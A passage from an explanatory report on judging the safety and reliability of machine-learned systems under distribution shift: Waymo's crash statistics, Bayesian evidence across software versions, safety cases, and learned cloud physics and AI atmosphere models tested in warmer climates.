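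How long it will take to show that driverless cars are safer depends on how much safer they are. If their true death rate were 80% below the national rate, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing it. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. If the true death rate were only 20% below the national rate, Waymo would need another 55 years.

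None of this contradicts Kalra and Paddock, who asked what developers could demonstrate before release. Nearly all of Waymo's evidence comes from cars already operating without drivers, so it couldn't have justified the decision to remove the drivers.

### When old miles count for new software

Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for useful statistics. That is true, but it makes the total a poor measure of the latest release. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. Over its first 5 million miles it would have about seven, instead of three or four. A release with the old rate would have at least seven about 5% of the time, so the increase could be bad luck. The overall reduction would still round to 82%.

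Waymo's results so far are good evidence that its system works in more than one city. Its injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. However, Waymo notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall. It plans to reach Toronto, where snow is common in winter, in 2028.

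*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows when evidence from one version or city can count towards another. It uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor normally assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate and updates these beliefs as results arrive. When failures are rare, arbitrary choices of starting beliefs can strongly affect the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, such as "90% confidence that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

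With that starting confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the hundredfold goal needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

Now suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles, and engineers are 99% confident that a new version is no worse. The least favourable starting beliefs, expressed as 100 points, are:

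- 89 points that both versions are a hundred times safer than human drivers
- 10 points that both are very slightly worse than human drivers
- 1 point that the old version is almost perfect but the new one is very slightly worse than human drivers

If both versions are slightly worse than human drivers, the old version had only a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the 10 points shrink to 4.7. The 89 points fall only to 88.3, because the old version was very likely to drive that far without a death if it was that safe. The last point is for the case in which the old version is almost perfect, so it doesn't shrink. Confidence in the new version is now 88.3 out of 94, or 93.9%, just short of 95%.

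The new version must make up the difference with its own driving. After it drives 19 million miles without a death, the two doubts shrink to 3.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and confidence reaches 95%.

If the engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, all the old miles would count and the new version would need no more. But if they were only 80% confident, the last possibility would start with 20 points and the first with 70. Even if the old miles ruled out the middle possibility completely, the first would have 70 of the remaining 90 points, or 78%, so no number of old miles could be enough. The new version would need about 170 million miles of its own. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

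The crucial number is therefore the engineers' confidence that the change did no harm, which has to come from evidence other than the old mileage. Such evidence is hard to get for a retrained network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations nobody meant to change. The calculation also treats miles as independent tests, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to allow for doubt about their independence.

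### Simulated miles

Simulation is an obvious source of that confidence. Before a new release carries a passenger, engineers can put it through the same near-collision thousands of times at slightly different speeds, and test it in emergencies that a car might meet once in a million miles. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

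Simulation can also estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated everyday traffic. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. The simulator gave the planning software the correct positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so none of these crashes involved perception errors. This poor result is more informative than a good one would have been, because real cameras and other sensors make mistakes.

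The value of simulated miles depends on how accurate the simulator is. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, note that friction and other complex interactions are hard to model, and that small variations in a simulation can prevent a driving policy from transferring to the road. Snow changes both tyre grip and what the sensors detect. A billion miles without a failure in simulated snow would tightly bound the failure rate in the simulator, but the simulator could still differ greatly from a real winter. Reconstructed human crashes are limited in a different way, because they can't include types of crash that only driverless cars have.

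Conservative Bayesian inference offers a sensible way to use simulation results. They can raise the starting confidence, which road miles can then test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends some road testing for every software version, even when earlier versions show steady improvement.

### Safety cases and the edge of the operational domain

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. For instance, the claim that a car avoids pedestrians might be divided into claims that it detects them in time and that it brakes hard enough. Waymo says it uses safety cases, with acceptance criteria, to decide whether each new release is ready, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

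The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. During scoping, developers state their assumptions about the operational domain, the environment in which the system will work. In the data stage, they must justify that the data are relevant to that environment and cover it adequately. At deployment, they should provide for checks during operation that the assumptions still hold, and for some way of limiting the risk if they fail. To include new conditions in the operational domain, they have to go back to the earlier stages and revise the requirements, data and tests.

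UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and the organisation that runs it. The developer must define the operational domain, identify the hazards of leaving it, and argue that a vehicle that leaves it will respond acceptably, perhaps by stopping somewhere safe. The standard doesn't require a particular number of miles or set a maximum crash rate, but it does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case. For example, a car company might set a limit on how often its cars detect a pedestrian late. If the cars exceed the limit, the related claim is in doubt and the company has to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt.

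A crash count can miss a fault in how a driverless car operates. In May 2026, after more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites. NHTSA's records contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), so the fault had not appeared there as a crash. The total mileage gave little evidence about freeway driving because few of the miles were on freeways. In safety-case terms, Waymo narrowed the operational domain until it could support its safety claim again.

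To extend the domain to snow, a developer following AMLAS would need training and test data from snowy roads. UL 4600 would also require an argument about what the car does when the snow becomes too heavy. The 271.3 million miles could support that argument only to the extent that engineers could justify the claim that the car is no more dangerous in snow than on the roads it already drives on, using winter trials and simulations checked against those trials.

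## Learned cloud physics inside climate models

Nobody can collect data from the climate of 2070 to test the models that predict it. Climate models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. The cells in current models are usually 50 to 100 kilometres wide, while a cloud may be only a few hundred metres across. Clouds still affect the result, because they carry heat and moisture upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain. Each model therefore includes a parameterisation, a simplified scheme that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's average conditions. Researchers have tuned these schemes for decades, but errors in them are still a major reason why projections of global warming differ.

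Cloud-resolving models have grid cells of 4 kilometres or less and simulate storm clouds directly, but they need too much computing time to run globally for more than a few years. A neural network can learn from a short cloud-resolving simulation and then replace the cloud parameterisation in an ordinary climate model. The rest of the model still calculates winds and pressure from the laws of physics, unlike AI models that replace the whole atmospheric model.

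In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) built such a hybrid for an imaginary ocean-covered planet with fixed sea surface temperatures and no seasons. Their training data came from a global model with a small cloud model inside every grid column. The global model advanced in 30-minute steps and the cloud models in 20-second steps. One simulated year supplied about 140 million samples.

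Each sample describes one column of air at one time. The 94 inputs are the temperature, humidity and north-south wind at 30 heights, plus the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight and two flows of heat from the surface. The 65 outputs are the rates of heating and moistening at each height, four radiation totals and the rainfall. The network has nine layers of 256 units and about 567,000 adjustable numbers. It made the whole climate model run about ten times as fast.

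### Offline error and online behaviour

An offline test runs the network on stored inputs and compares its outputs with the stored correct ones. An online test, also called a coupled test, runs the network inside the climate model. The network's heating and moistening change the column, and the winds carry the change to neighbouring columns, so at the next time step, half an hour later, the network receives inputs that it helped to produce. Five simulated years contain about 88,000 of these steps. An online test is therefore a rollout and can reveal self-induced shift.

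Rasp and colleagues' network performed well when run inside the climate model. After the model had a year to settle, five-year simulations were stable, and a test run lasted 50 years. The average climate, the frequency of extreme rainfall and the large waves of tropical weather all closely matched those of the original model. A conventional parameterisation reproduced the extreme rainfall and the waves poorly. Total energy did not drift, although the training did not require the network to conserve it. The main weakness was that heating and moistening varied too little near low clouds.

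Networks with one or two hidden layers became unstable or produced unrealistic patterns. Four layers were enough for good results. Beyond four layers, lower training error had little connection with better simulations.

The network with the lowest offline error can even be the wrong one to use. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to replace the deep convection scheme in a global model with realistic geography. Deep convection is the rising air that produces storm clouds. The original scheme is inactive in about 90% of columns, but an earlier network produced slight convection in many of those columns. They therefore added a second network that estimates the probability that convection is active. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the new scheme outputs zero.

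The scheme had the lowest offline error per column when the threshold was set to zero, so that convection was always on. But in a five-year simulation, this version produced far too much high cloud, and raising the threshold to 0.5 removed much of the excess. The spurious convection was a small error in any one column, but it kept adding moisture to regions that rarely have storms. The problem was partly visible offline when the researchers averaged the outputs around each circle of latitude, which showed that the always-on version's heating and moistening were much too strong.

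### A warmer sea surface

Rasp and colleagues then changed the sea surface temperatures in their simulation. They first added a pattern of warm and cool regions that was absent from the network's training data and raised some temperatures by up to 3 kelvin (K), equivalent to a rise of 3 degrees Celsius. The simulation remained stable, and its average temperatures in the lower atmosphere were within 1 K of the original model's.

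The network did worse when the sea surface was 4 K warmer everywhere. The tropical rain belt became blurred, unrealistic heating patterns developed near the surface, and temperature errors were large. When a network trained only on the warmer climate was used in the original climate, its results were realistic at the equator but wrong at the poles, where the air was colder than anything in its training data.

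A third network was trained on half a year of data from each climate, so it had no more data than the others. It performed well in both climates and at the temperatures in between, for which it had no training data. It also reproduced the increase in extreme rainfall with warming. The network could interpolate between climates but not extrapolate far beyond them, which suggests that modellers should run their computationally intensive cloud simulations at the extremes of the climates they expect. But modellers cannot check a simulation of a future climate against observations, so a network trained on one will also learn its errors.

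In *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection* (2018), Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer used a random forest instead of a neural network. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and returns the average of the training outputs that reached the same endpoint. If every training output conserves energy, their average does too, so the forest conserves energy automatically.

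The forest also can't produce a value more extreme than those in its training data. This prevents wild extrapolation, but the forest gives air hotter than any training example roughly the same answer as the hottest examples, however much hotter it is. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) report in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* that the forest performed poorly in the tropics of a climate 6.5 K warmer than its training climate. Neural networks have no such limit on their outputs, and Beucler and colleagues found that training them in different ways on the same data can give drastically different predictions outside it.

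### Inputs that change less with warming

Beucler and colleagues tried to avoid extrapolation by changing the inputs. Climate models usually record specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air. Warm air can hold more vapour, so a warmer climate produces values that never occur in a colder one. Relative humidity divides the amount of vapour by the most that the air could hold at its temperature, and its distribution changes much less. The conversion is approximately

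RH = 1.606 × p × q / e(T)

where p is the air pressure, q is the specific humidity in kilograms per kilogram, and e(T) is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air at temperature T. The factor 1.606 is the ratio of the gas constants for water vapour and dry air.

Air pressure near sea level is about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa). The saturation pressure e(T) is about 31.7 hPa at 25 °C and 40.1 hPa at 29 °C.

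At 25 °C, with q = 0.0160: RH = 1.606 × 1,000 × 0.0160 / 31.7 = 0.81

At 29 °C, with q = 0.0202: RH = 1.606 × 1,000 × 0.0202 / 40.1 = 0.81

The warmer air contains 26% more vapour, but both samples have a relative humidity of 81%. Saturated air at 25 °C contains only 0.0197 kilograms of vapour per kilogram of air. If the training air at this pressure was never warmer than 25 °C, the warmer sample's value of 0.0202 is outside the training data, whereas a relative humidity of 81% is probably common in it.

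The team also replaced temperature with an estimate of buoyancy, which measures how strongly air lifted from the surface would tend to keep rising at each height. They divided the heat that evaporation carries upwards by the amount of extra vapour the air near the surface could hold. Some plausible alternatives failed, including the saturation deficit, which is the difference between the vapour that air could hold and the vapour it contains. In the example above, the deficit grows from 3.7 to about 4.8 grams per kilogram, so its distribution still spreads as the climate warms.

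The main offline test took models trained on an ocean planet 4 K colder than the reference climate and applied them to one 4 K warmer than the reference. Another test kept the cold climate but added continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W² m⁻⁴, the units Beucler and colleagues used.

| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
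|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, transformed inputs and regularisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

On the cold ocean planet, the networks with original and transformed inputs were almost equally accurate, so the held-out error gave no reason to prefer either. On the warm planet, the network with original inputs had more than five times the error of the network with transformed inputs and did much worse than linear regression. Its error there grew as training on the cold planet continued. Some increase in error is unavoidable because the warm climate is harder to predict. The network with transformed inputs had an error of 422 on the warm planet, only about 17% higher than the 362 of a network trained on that climate.

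Continents caused a different kind of shift, which the new inputs only partly addressed. The transformed network did worse than linear regression until the team added two regularisation techniques, which are meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. In the same test between warm planets, even the regularised network had a higher error than regression, 567 against 507.

These simulations changed the sea surface temperature, but real warming also comes with more carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues' models took water vapour as an input but no other greenhouse gas, and their outputs included heating by radiation. With more carbon dioxide, the correct output for a column with the same inputs would be different. This would be concept shift, which converting the humidity could not remove.

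### Coupled runs in a warmer climate

The errors in that table were all measured offline. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) tested relative humidity inside a running model in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*. They trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs, using data from one climate on an ocean planet. They then tried to run each network for a year with the sea surface 4 K warmer.

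| Inputs | Runs that completed the year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity, temperature and surface conditions | 4.5% |
| The same, with relative humidity instead | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus wind, ozone and the angle of the sun | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous step | 14% |

The team chose the number of layers, learning rate and other settings at random, so these percentages don't estimate how often a carefully designed network would fail. The comparison between rows is more useful. Using relative humidity almost tripled the share of runs that finished. The test used only one of Beucler and colleagues' three transformations, and the full set may help more.

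Offline error again did not predict which design would work best. In the warmer climate, adding wind, ozone and the sun's angle increased the offline error compared with relative humidity alone, but more of the runs with these additions finished. The runs with the lowest online errors used information from the previous step, but the best of these networks in one climate was not necessarily the best in the other.

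Online performance in the original climate was also a limited guide to performance in the other climate. Among networks that completed the year in both, temperature error in one climate accounted for 82% of the variation in temperature error in the other, but much of this came from the specific-humidity networks. Without them, the figure fell to 40%, and the equivalent figure for humidity error fell from 61% to 25%. A modeller could use the original climate to reject poor designs, but would find it much harder to choose among the better ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that the changes to the inputs helped but did not remove the need for training data from several climates.

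Germain and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. In their realistic global model, using relative humidity also improved online results in a warmer climate. When they trained the scheme on data from the warmer climate instead, it performed similarly in present and warmer conditions, whereas Rasp and colleagues' network trained on a warmer climate failed at the poles. One possible reason for the difference is that Germain and colleagues' scheme handles only deep convection, which is uncommon near the poles, and leaves radiation to conventional physics.

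### Learning from future inputs without future answers

Finding good transformations by hand takes expertise and many attempts. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) developed a method that learns such transformations from data. It uses inputs from both the original climate and one 4 K warmer, but correct outputs only from the original climate.

An encoder converts the temperature and moisture at each height into three numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original values from them, so the encoder can't simply discard information. Two of these numbers go to a predictor, which learns from the correct outputs for the original climate. Training also penalises any difference between the distributions of these two numbers in the two climates. The third number has no such penalty, so it can carry information the decoder needs that differs between climates.

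The penalty is the earth mover's distance. For two equal-sized sets of single numbers, this is the average gap between the numbers when both sets are sorted and paired in order. For the sets 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 5, every gap is 1, so the distance is 1.

Liu and O'Gorman compared the methods offline using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. With the original inputs, a network's mean R² fell from 0.72 in the original climate to 0.26 in the warmer one. With relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs, it fell from 0.72 to 0.46. With CERA, it fell from 0.75 to 0.53. CERA was the most accurate in both climates, although the hand-designed inputs gave more consistent results across training runs with different random starts.

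Inputs alone aren't enough to tell whether one model is accurate in both climates, which is the risk Ben-David and colleagues identified. An encoder could match warm air with the wrong kind of cooler air and still make the distributions agree. Liu and O'Gorman could check for this only because their simulation supplied the correct outputs for the warmer climate. With relative humidity, there is at least a physical reason to expect the relationship to carry over, since the point at which air saturates matters for cloud formation in any climate.

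### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed training a model on one season and testing it on the others, which requires no simulation of the future. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, so they treat the change of season as a covariate shift, like the one they expect from climate change.

They measured the size of each shift with the energy distance:

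ED = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from one set of data, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other, and E means the average. The formula compares distances between the two sets with distances within each. Suppose winter temperatures are equally likely to be 0 or 2 degrees, and summer temperatures 10 or 12. A winter value and a summer value differ by 10 on average, while two draws from the same season differ by 1 on average, so the energy distance is 2 × 10 − 1 − 1 = 18. The energy distance between two identical distributions is 0. The actual calculation uses many variables at once.

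Summer weather may be harder to predict, so a higher error in summer doesn't necessarily mean that a winter-trained model has failed to adapt. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore used a relative error. For a winter-trained model tested on summer data, this is its error divided by that of a summer-trained model of the same design on the same data. If the errors are 6 and 4, the relative error is 1.5, so the shift has increased the error by half.

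The team applied the test to seven network designs, including the five best entries in a public competition to emulate cloud physics. They trained each design separately on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random starts, for a total of 336 models. They then tested each model on the three other seasons, which gave 1,008 results. The relative error generally increased with the energy distance in every region and for every design. Within regions, the correlation between the energy distance and the logarithm of the relative error ranged from 0.45 to 0.57, so the energy distance accounted for about a fifth to a third of the variation in that logarithm.

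Some of the exceptions make physical sense. For radiation, winter-trained models did better in spring than in autumn, even though spring was further from winter by energy distance. This was mainly because infrared radiation reaching the ground depends mostly on temperature and humidity, which in spring are still close to their winter values. The energy distance also counts differences in variables that matter little for this task. For some cloud changes, autumn-trained models did better on summer data than summer-trained models. The autumn data covered nearly the whole range of summer values, so these models were interpolating.

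This interpolation also limits what the seasonal test can show about a working model, which would normally train on the whole year. A design that fails when trained only on winter data might work under moderate warming if it were trained on summer data too. The test therefore assesses a design and its training method more directly than it assesses the model that will make the projection.

### Checking the seasonal test against four decades

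Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 200 small networks, each with different settings, to test whether seasonal errors predict errors under climate change. The networks estimated monthly rainfall from near-surface temperature, the total water vapour in the air column, and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model.

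The team trained one version of each design on one season and tested it on the opposite season. They trained a second version on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested it on data from 2019 to 2025. After excluding designs that fitted their training data poorly, the team compared the two test errors. In three of four regions, designs with lower errors on the opposite season also tended to have lower errors on the later years.

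The relationship can fail when climate change has little effect on the differences between designs. If 200 networks all lose about the same small amount of accuracy over four decades, their ranking depends mostly on chance, and no seasonal test can predict it. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues suggest detecting such cases in advance by dividing each design's test error by its training error and checking how much this ratio varies between designs. For the climate test, this requires correct rainfall values from the later period. Such values exist for 2019 to 2025 but not for 2070, so a modeller would have to rely on simulations or assume that the past pattern continues.

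The check supports using seasons to choose between designs, but it doesn't show how large the errors will be in a much warmer climate. It also concerns monthly rainfall, which is much simpler to estimate than heating and moistening throughout a column every half hour. Seasons can't reproduce the effect of a large rise in carbon dioxide, so good results across seasons would not rule out the concept shift in radiation.

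### Accuracy against robustness

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also examined whether building physical knowledge into a model makes it more robust, using two outputs: the sunlight absorbed at the surface and the infrared radiation reaching it from above. One model consisted of standard physical formulas for clear and cloudy skies and had 38 adjustable numbers, while two ordinary neural networks had about 8.4 million and 7.6 million.

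A fourth model, the compositional network, kept the division between clear and cloudy skies but replaced the formulas with four small networks, one for each combination of sky and type of radiation. Together they had about 2.1 million adjustable numbers. Each network received only the inputs relevant to its task. The clear-sky infrared network, for example, received humidity, temperature, pressure and the infrared radiation leaving the surface. The model then combined the clear and cloudy outputs using a weight based on cloudiness.

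The physical model had the smallest increase in relative error when the season changed, but it was the least accurate on its training season. The ordinary networks were accurate on their training season but lost more accuracy when the season changed. The compositional network was between the two, more robust than the ordinary networks and much more accurate than the physical model on the training season. This pattern held for all four training seasons, with ten random starts for each.

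A model can have a lower relative error and still be less accurate. Suppose the physical model's error on summer data is 10 when trained on summer and 11 when trained on winter, while a network's errors are 4 and 6. The physical model's relative error is 1.1 and the network's is 1.5, but the winter-trained network is still much more accurate in summer. Similarly, in the experiment, the larger of the two ordinary networks lost accuracy faster than the more robust models but remained more accurate than they were on every season tested.

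The best model for a climate projection therefore depends on how far the climate will shift. If the network's error keeps growing with the shift, the compositional or physical model will eventually become the better choice, but the seasonal tests did not reach that point. The compositional network also needs experts to define its regimes and choose the inputs for each. They could do this for radiation because the physics of clear and cloudy skies is well understood, but it may be harder for processes such as convection.

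## AI models of the whole atmosphere: warmer oceans and record-breaking weather

Rasp and colleagues' cloud network calculates only part of the weather and leaves the winds to a physical model. Some newer models learn how the whole atmosphere behaves from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used. One of them, ACE2, comes from the Allen Institute for AI and has about 450 million adjustable numbers. It divides the atmosphere into eight layers and into cells one degree wide. Its inputs are the temperature, humidity and wind in every cell at one moment, plus some outside conditions: sea surface temperature, sea ice, incoming sunlight and, in the original version, carbon dioxide. Its output is the atmosphere six hours later:

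next state = network(current state, outside conditions)

The program feeds this output back in as the current state, replaces the surface temperature over the ocean with the prescribed value, and repeats. A rollout from 1979 to 2024 takes about 67,000 six-hour steps. Training minimises the error after one step, so it does not directly optimise the model's climate, meaning its averages over decades.

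NeuralGCM, from Google, keeps a dynamical core, the part of a conventional model that calculates large-scale air movements from the laws of physics. A neural network supplies the effects of everything else, including clouds and radiation. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of the atmosphere for given sea temperatures, rather than stepping forward in time. It starts each one from random noise, which it gradually removes.

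These models need far less computing power than physical ones, which makes them attractive for climate projections, but their projections are even harder to check than those of the cloud networks. Rasp and colleagues could warm the sea in the simulation that produced their training data, rerun it and compare the results. Nobody can do that with ERA5, because it depends on past observations. Researchers have to rely on substitutes for the future climate, each of which differs from it in its own way.

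### Eight models and a held-out decade

The largest comparison so far is the first phase of the AI weather and climate model intercomparison project, or AIMIP. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models from six groups. The rules allowed training only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The groups then ran each model five times from October 1978 to the end of 2024, supplying the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice throughout. The last ten years served as the test.

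The rules also banned carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rose steadily during the training years, so a network can use it to infer the date and learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños (periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific). But without this input, the models face concept shift if the relationship between sea temperature and carbon dioxide changes, as do Beucler and colleagues' networks, which also lacked it.

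Henn and colleagues judged the models on five things:

- the error in their average climate
- their long-term trends
- their response to El Niño
- how much the weather varied from day to day
- their response to a sea surface 2 K or 4 K warmer everywhere

The models did well on much of this. Most had smaller errors in their average climate than CM4, a physical model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and most reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favor, because they had trained on ERA5, which was also the standard for the test, and nobody had tuned CM4 to it. For most variables, the AI models produced slightly too little day-to-day variation, typically 2% to 10% too little.

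The models disagreed much more about warming. The table leaves out the coarser of two NeuralGCM submissions because both came from the same simulation.

| Model | How it produces the weather | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a sea 2 K or 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Physical core with a network | Closer to ERA5 | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Six-hour steps | Closer to ERA5 | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
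| ArchesWeather | Steps between daily averages | Closer to ERA5 | Warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ArchesWeatherGen | The same, with random sampling | Closer to ERA5 | Warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Six-hour steps | Underestimated | Too little warming over sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Separate snapshots | Underestimated | Too little warming over sea, cooling over land |
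| MD-1.5 | One-month steps | Underestimated | Too little warming over sea, cooling over land |

It is implausible that land would cool when the whole ocean warms. In physical models, land consistently warms more than the sea, for reasons climate scientists understand well.

The three models that underestimated the recent warming are also the three that cooled the land. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the chance of such a match among seven models would be 1 in 35, or 1 in 20 if the two closely related ArchesWeather models count as one. This is weak evidence that the held-out decade was a useful warning. Passing the test on that decade did not guarantee success, since both ArchesWeather models passed and still missed the extra warming over land.

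DLESyM produced one of the better results, but its developers submitted a version already trained on data up to June 2016, which included a year and a half of the test decade. This leakage could have improved its score for recent warming. It can't explain the model's good response to a much warmer sea, because ERA5 contains no examples of one.

ACE2.1's failure is more puzzling, because an earlier version of ACE2 had reproduced the historical warming. Henn and colleagues think the earlier version probably did so because it received carbon dioxide as an input. If so, it may have learned to link warm air with a high carbon dioxide concentration, or simply with a later date, without learning much about how a warmer sea heats the air over land. Either link would give the right answer for the past few decades.

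Banning carbon dioxide as an input does not solve the problem, because the sea has warmed as carbon dioxide has risen. In the journal's public review of *AIMIP Phase 1*, an anonymous referee called sea temperatures a "back-door" through which information about human influence reaches the models. The referee suspected that the models with almost no warming trend had made less use of sea temperatures in training. A model that reproduces the warming trend well may therefore have learned a correlation that holds only while carbon dioxide and sea temperature rise together as they did between 1979 and 2014.

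A more mundane explanation is how each group filled the gaps over land in the map of sea temperatures. The cBottle team used a constant 290 K even when the sea warmed, which created contrasts at the coast unlike those in the training data. DLESyM's developers spread nearby ocean values across the land, so the filled values warmed too. But this can't fully explain the differences, because ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM both combine the ocean values with separate values for land, and they produced very different results.

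### Two degrees warmer everywhere

In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) looked more closely at the errors AI models make over a warmer ocean. They ran ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle for ten years with ordinary sea temperatures and ten years with the sea 2 K warmer, and compared the changes with those in AM4, a physical model. They used the original version of ACE2, which takes carbon dioxide as an input, and held the concentration fixed.

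In NeuralGCM, the land warmed more than the sea, as it did in AM4. In ACE2, some land areas warmed and others cooled, which fits the suspicion that its historical land warming depended on rising carbon dioxide. cBottle generates sea surface temperatures along with the rest of the snapshot, and these rose by less than the imposed 2 K, which left the ocean closer to the climate of the training data.

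In all three models, total rainfall rose by roughly 3% for each degree of warming, about as much as in physical models. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced a well-known pattern in which wet regions get wetter and dry ones drier. cBottle lacks the evaporation data needed to check this. Zhang and Merlis suggest that today's weather already contains the information needed to predict these changes. Warm air holds more vapour than cold air, and moist columns of air produce more rain than dry ones. A network can learn both relationships from existing differences between places and days.

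They measured extreme rainfall by the daily total that each place exceeds on one day in a thousand. In the tropics, this rose by the following amounts per degree of warming:

- AM4: 4.6%
- cBottle: 4.5%
- NeuralGCM: 3.8%
- ACE2: 3.1%

cBottle does best of the three on this measure, but its energy budget is unrealistic when the ocean is 2 K warmer everywhere. A warmer planet should radiate enough extra energy to space to limit further warming. In cBottle, the extra sunlight absorbed exceeded the extra energy radiated, so an ocean that was free to respond would have kept warming without limit. cBottle's response was stable when the researchers warmed only patches of the ocean. Warm patches resemble El Niño, which occurs in the training data, whereas uniform warming of 2 K does not.

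Even the rainfall results were partly luck. In the tropics, rain becomes heavy once a column of air contains more than about 50 millimetres of water. Warming raises that threshold in AM4, and it also rose in the machine-learned models, though by differing amounts. If the threshold rises too little, a model produces too much rain. The machine-learned models also produced too little extra rain from the wettest columns, which partly offset that error.

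NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall. Only these two had the amplified warming high above the tropics and the stronger high-altitude winds that physical models predict. The obvious explanation is that both have a dynamical core, which keeps winds and temperatures consistent with each other, though Zhang and Merlis note that differences in training could also have contributed. NeuralGCM still had faults, including too much cooling in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather.

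It also became unstable when run with the sea temperatures used for ACE2 raised by 2 K, so Zhang and Merlis gave it a different set. The public version drifted and eventually failed on three kinds of NVIDIA processor, and they had to move the runs to Google's own chips. Whether a ten-year simulation finishes can therefore depend on the hardware, much as the failures Jia and Rinard reported depended on the software. Test results need to be reported with the hardware as well as the model.

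Both studies judge machine-learned models against a physical model in place of the truth, and they use almost the same one, since AM4 is the atmospheric part of CM4. Relying on it matters little where physical models agree, as they do on the extra warming over land. Physical models differ considerably on cloud changes, so a mismatch with AM4 there is weak evidence that a machine-learned model is wrong.

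### Withheld levels of carbon dioxide

A different approach is to train on simulations of several climates and withhold one for testing. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *ACE2-SOM*, using simulations from a physical model called SHiELD. They trained ACE2 on 40 simulated years at each of three carbon dioxide levels (about 363 parts per million, twice that and four times that) and tested it at three times the base level.

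Carbon dioxide warms the sea, so they connected ACE2 to a slab ocean, which treats the top of the sea as a single well-mixed layer:

ρ × C × h × (rate of warming) = F + Q

Here ρ is the density of water, C is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, h is the depth of the layer, F is the net energy arriving from above and Q is the heat that currents bring in. With the study's values of ρ = 1,000 and C = 4,000 and a layer 50 metres deep, an extra 4 watts per square metre warms the sea by 4 / (1,000 × 4,000 × 50) degrees per second, or about 0.6 K per year.

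At the unseen CO2 level, ACE2-SOM's errors in average surface temperature and rainfall were 74% and 70% smaller than those of a coarse version of SHiELD, a physical alternative that needs less computing. ACE2-SOM also reproduced the pattern of change, including the extra warming over land that ACE2 lacks when trained on ERA5. Rates of extreme rainfall rose by roughly 20% between the base climate and the one with tripled CO2, as they did in SHiELD. ACE2-SOM simulated about 1,500 years a day, more than 100 times as fast as the model it imitated.

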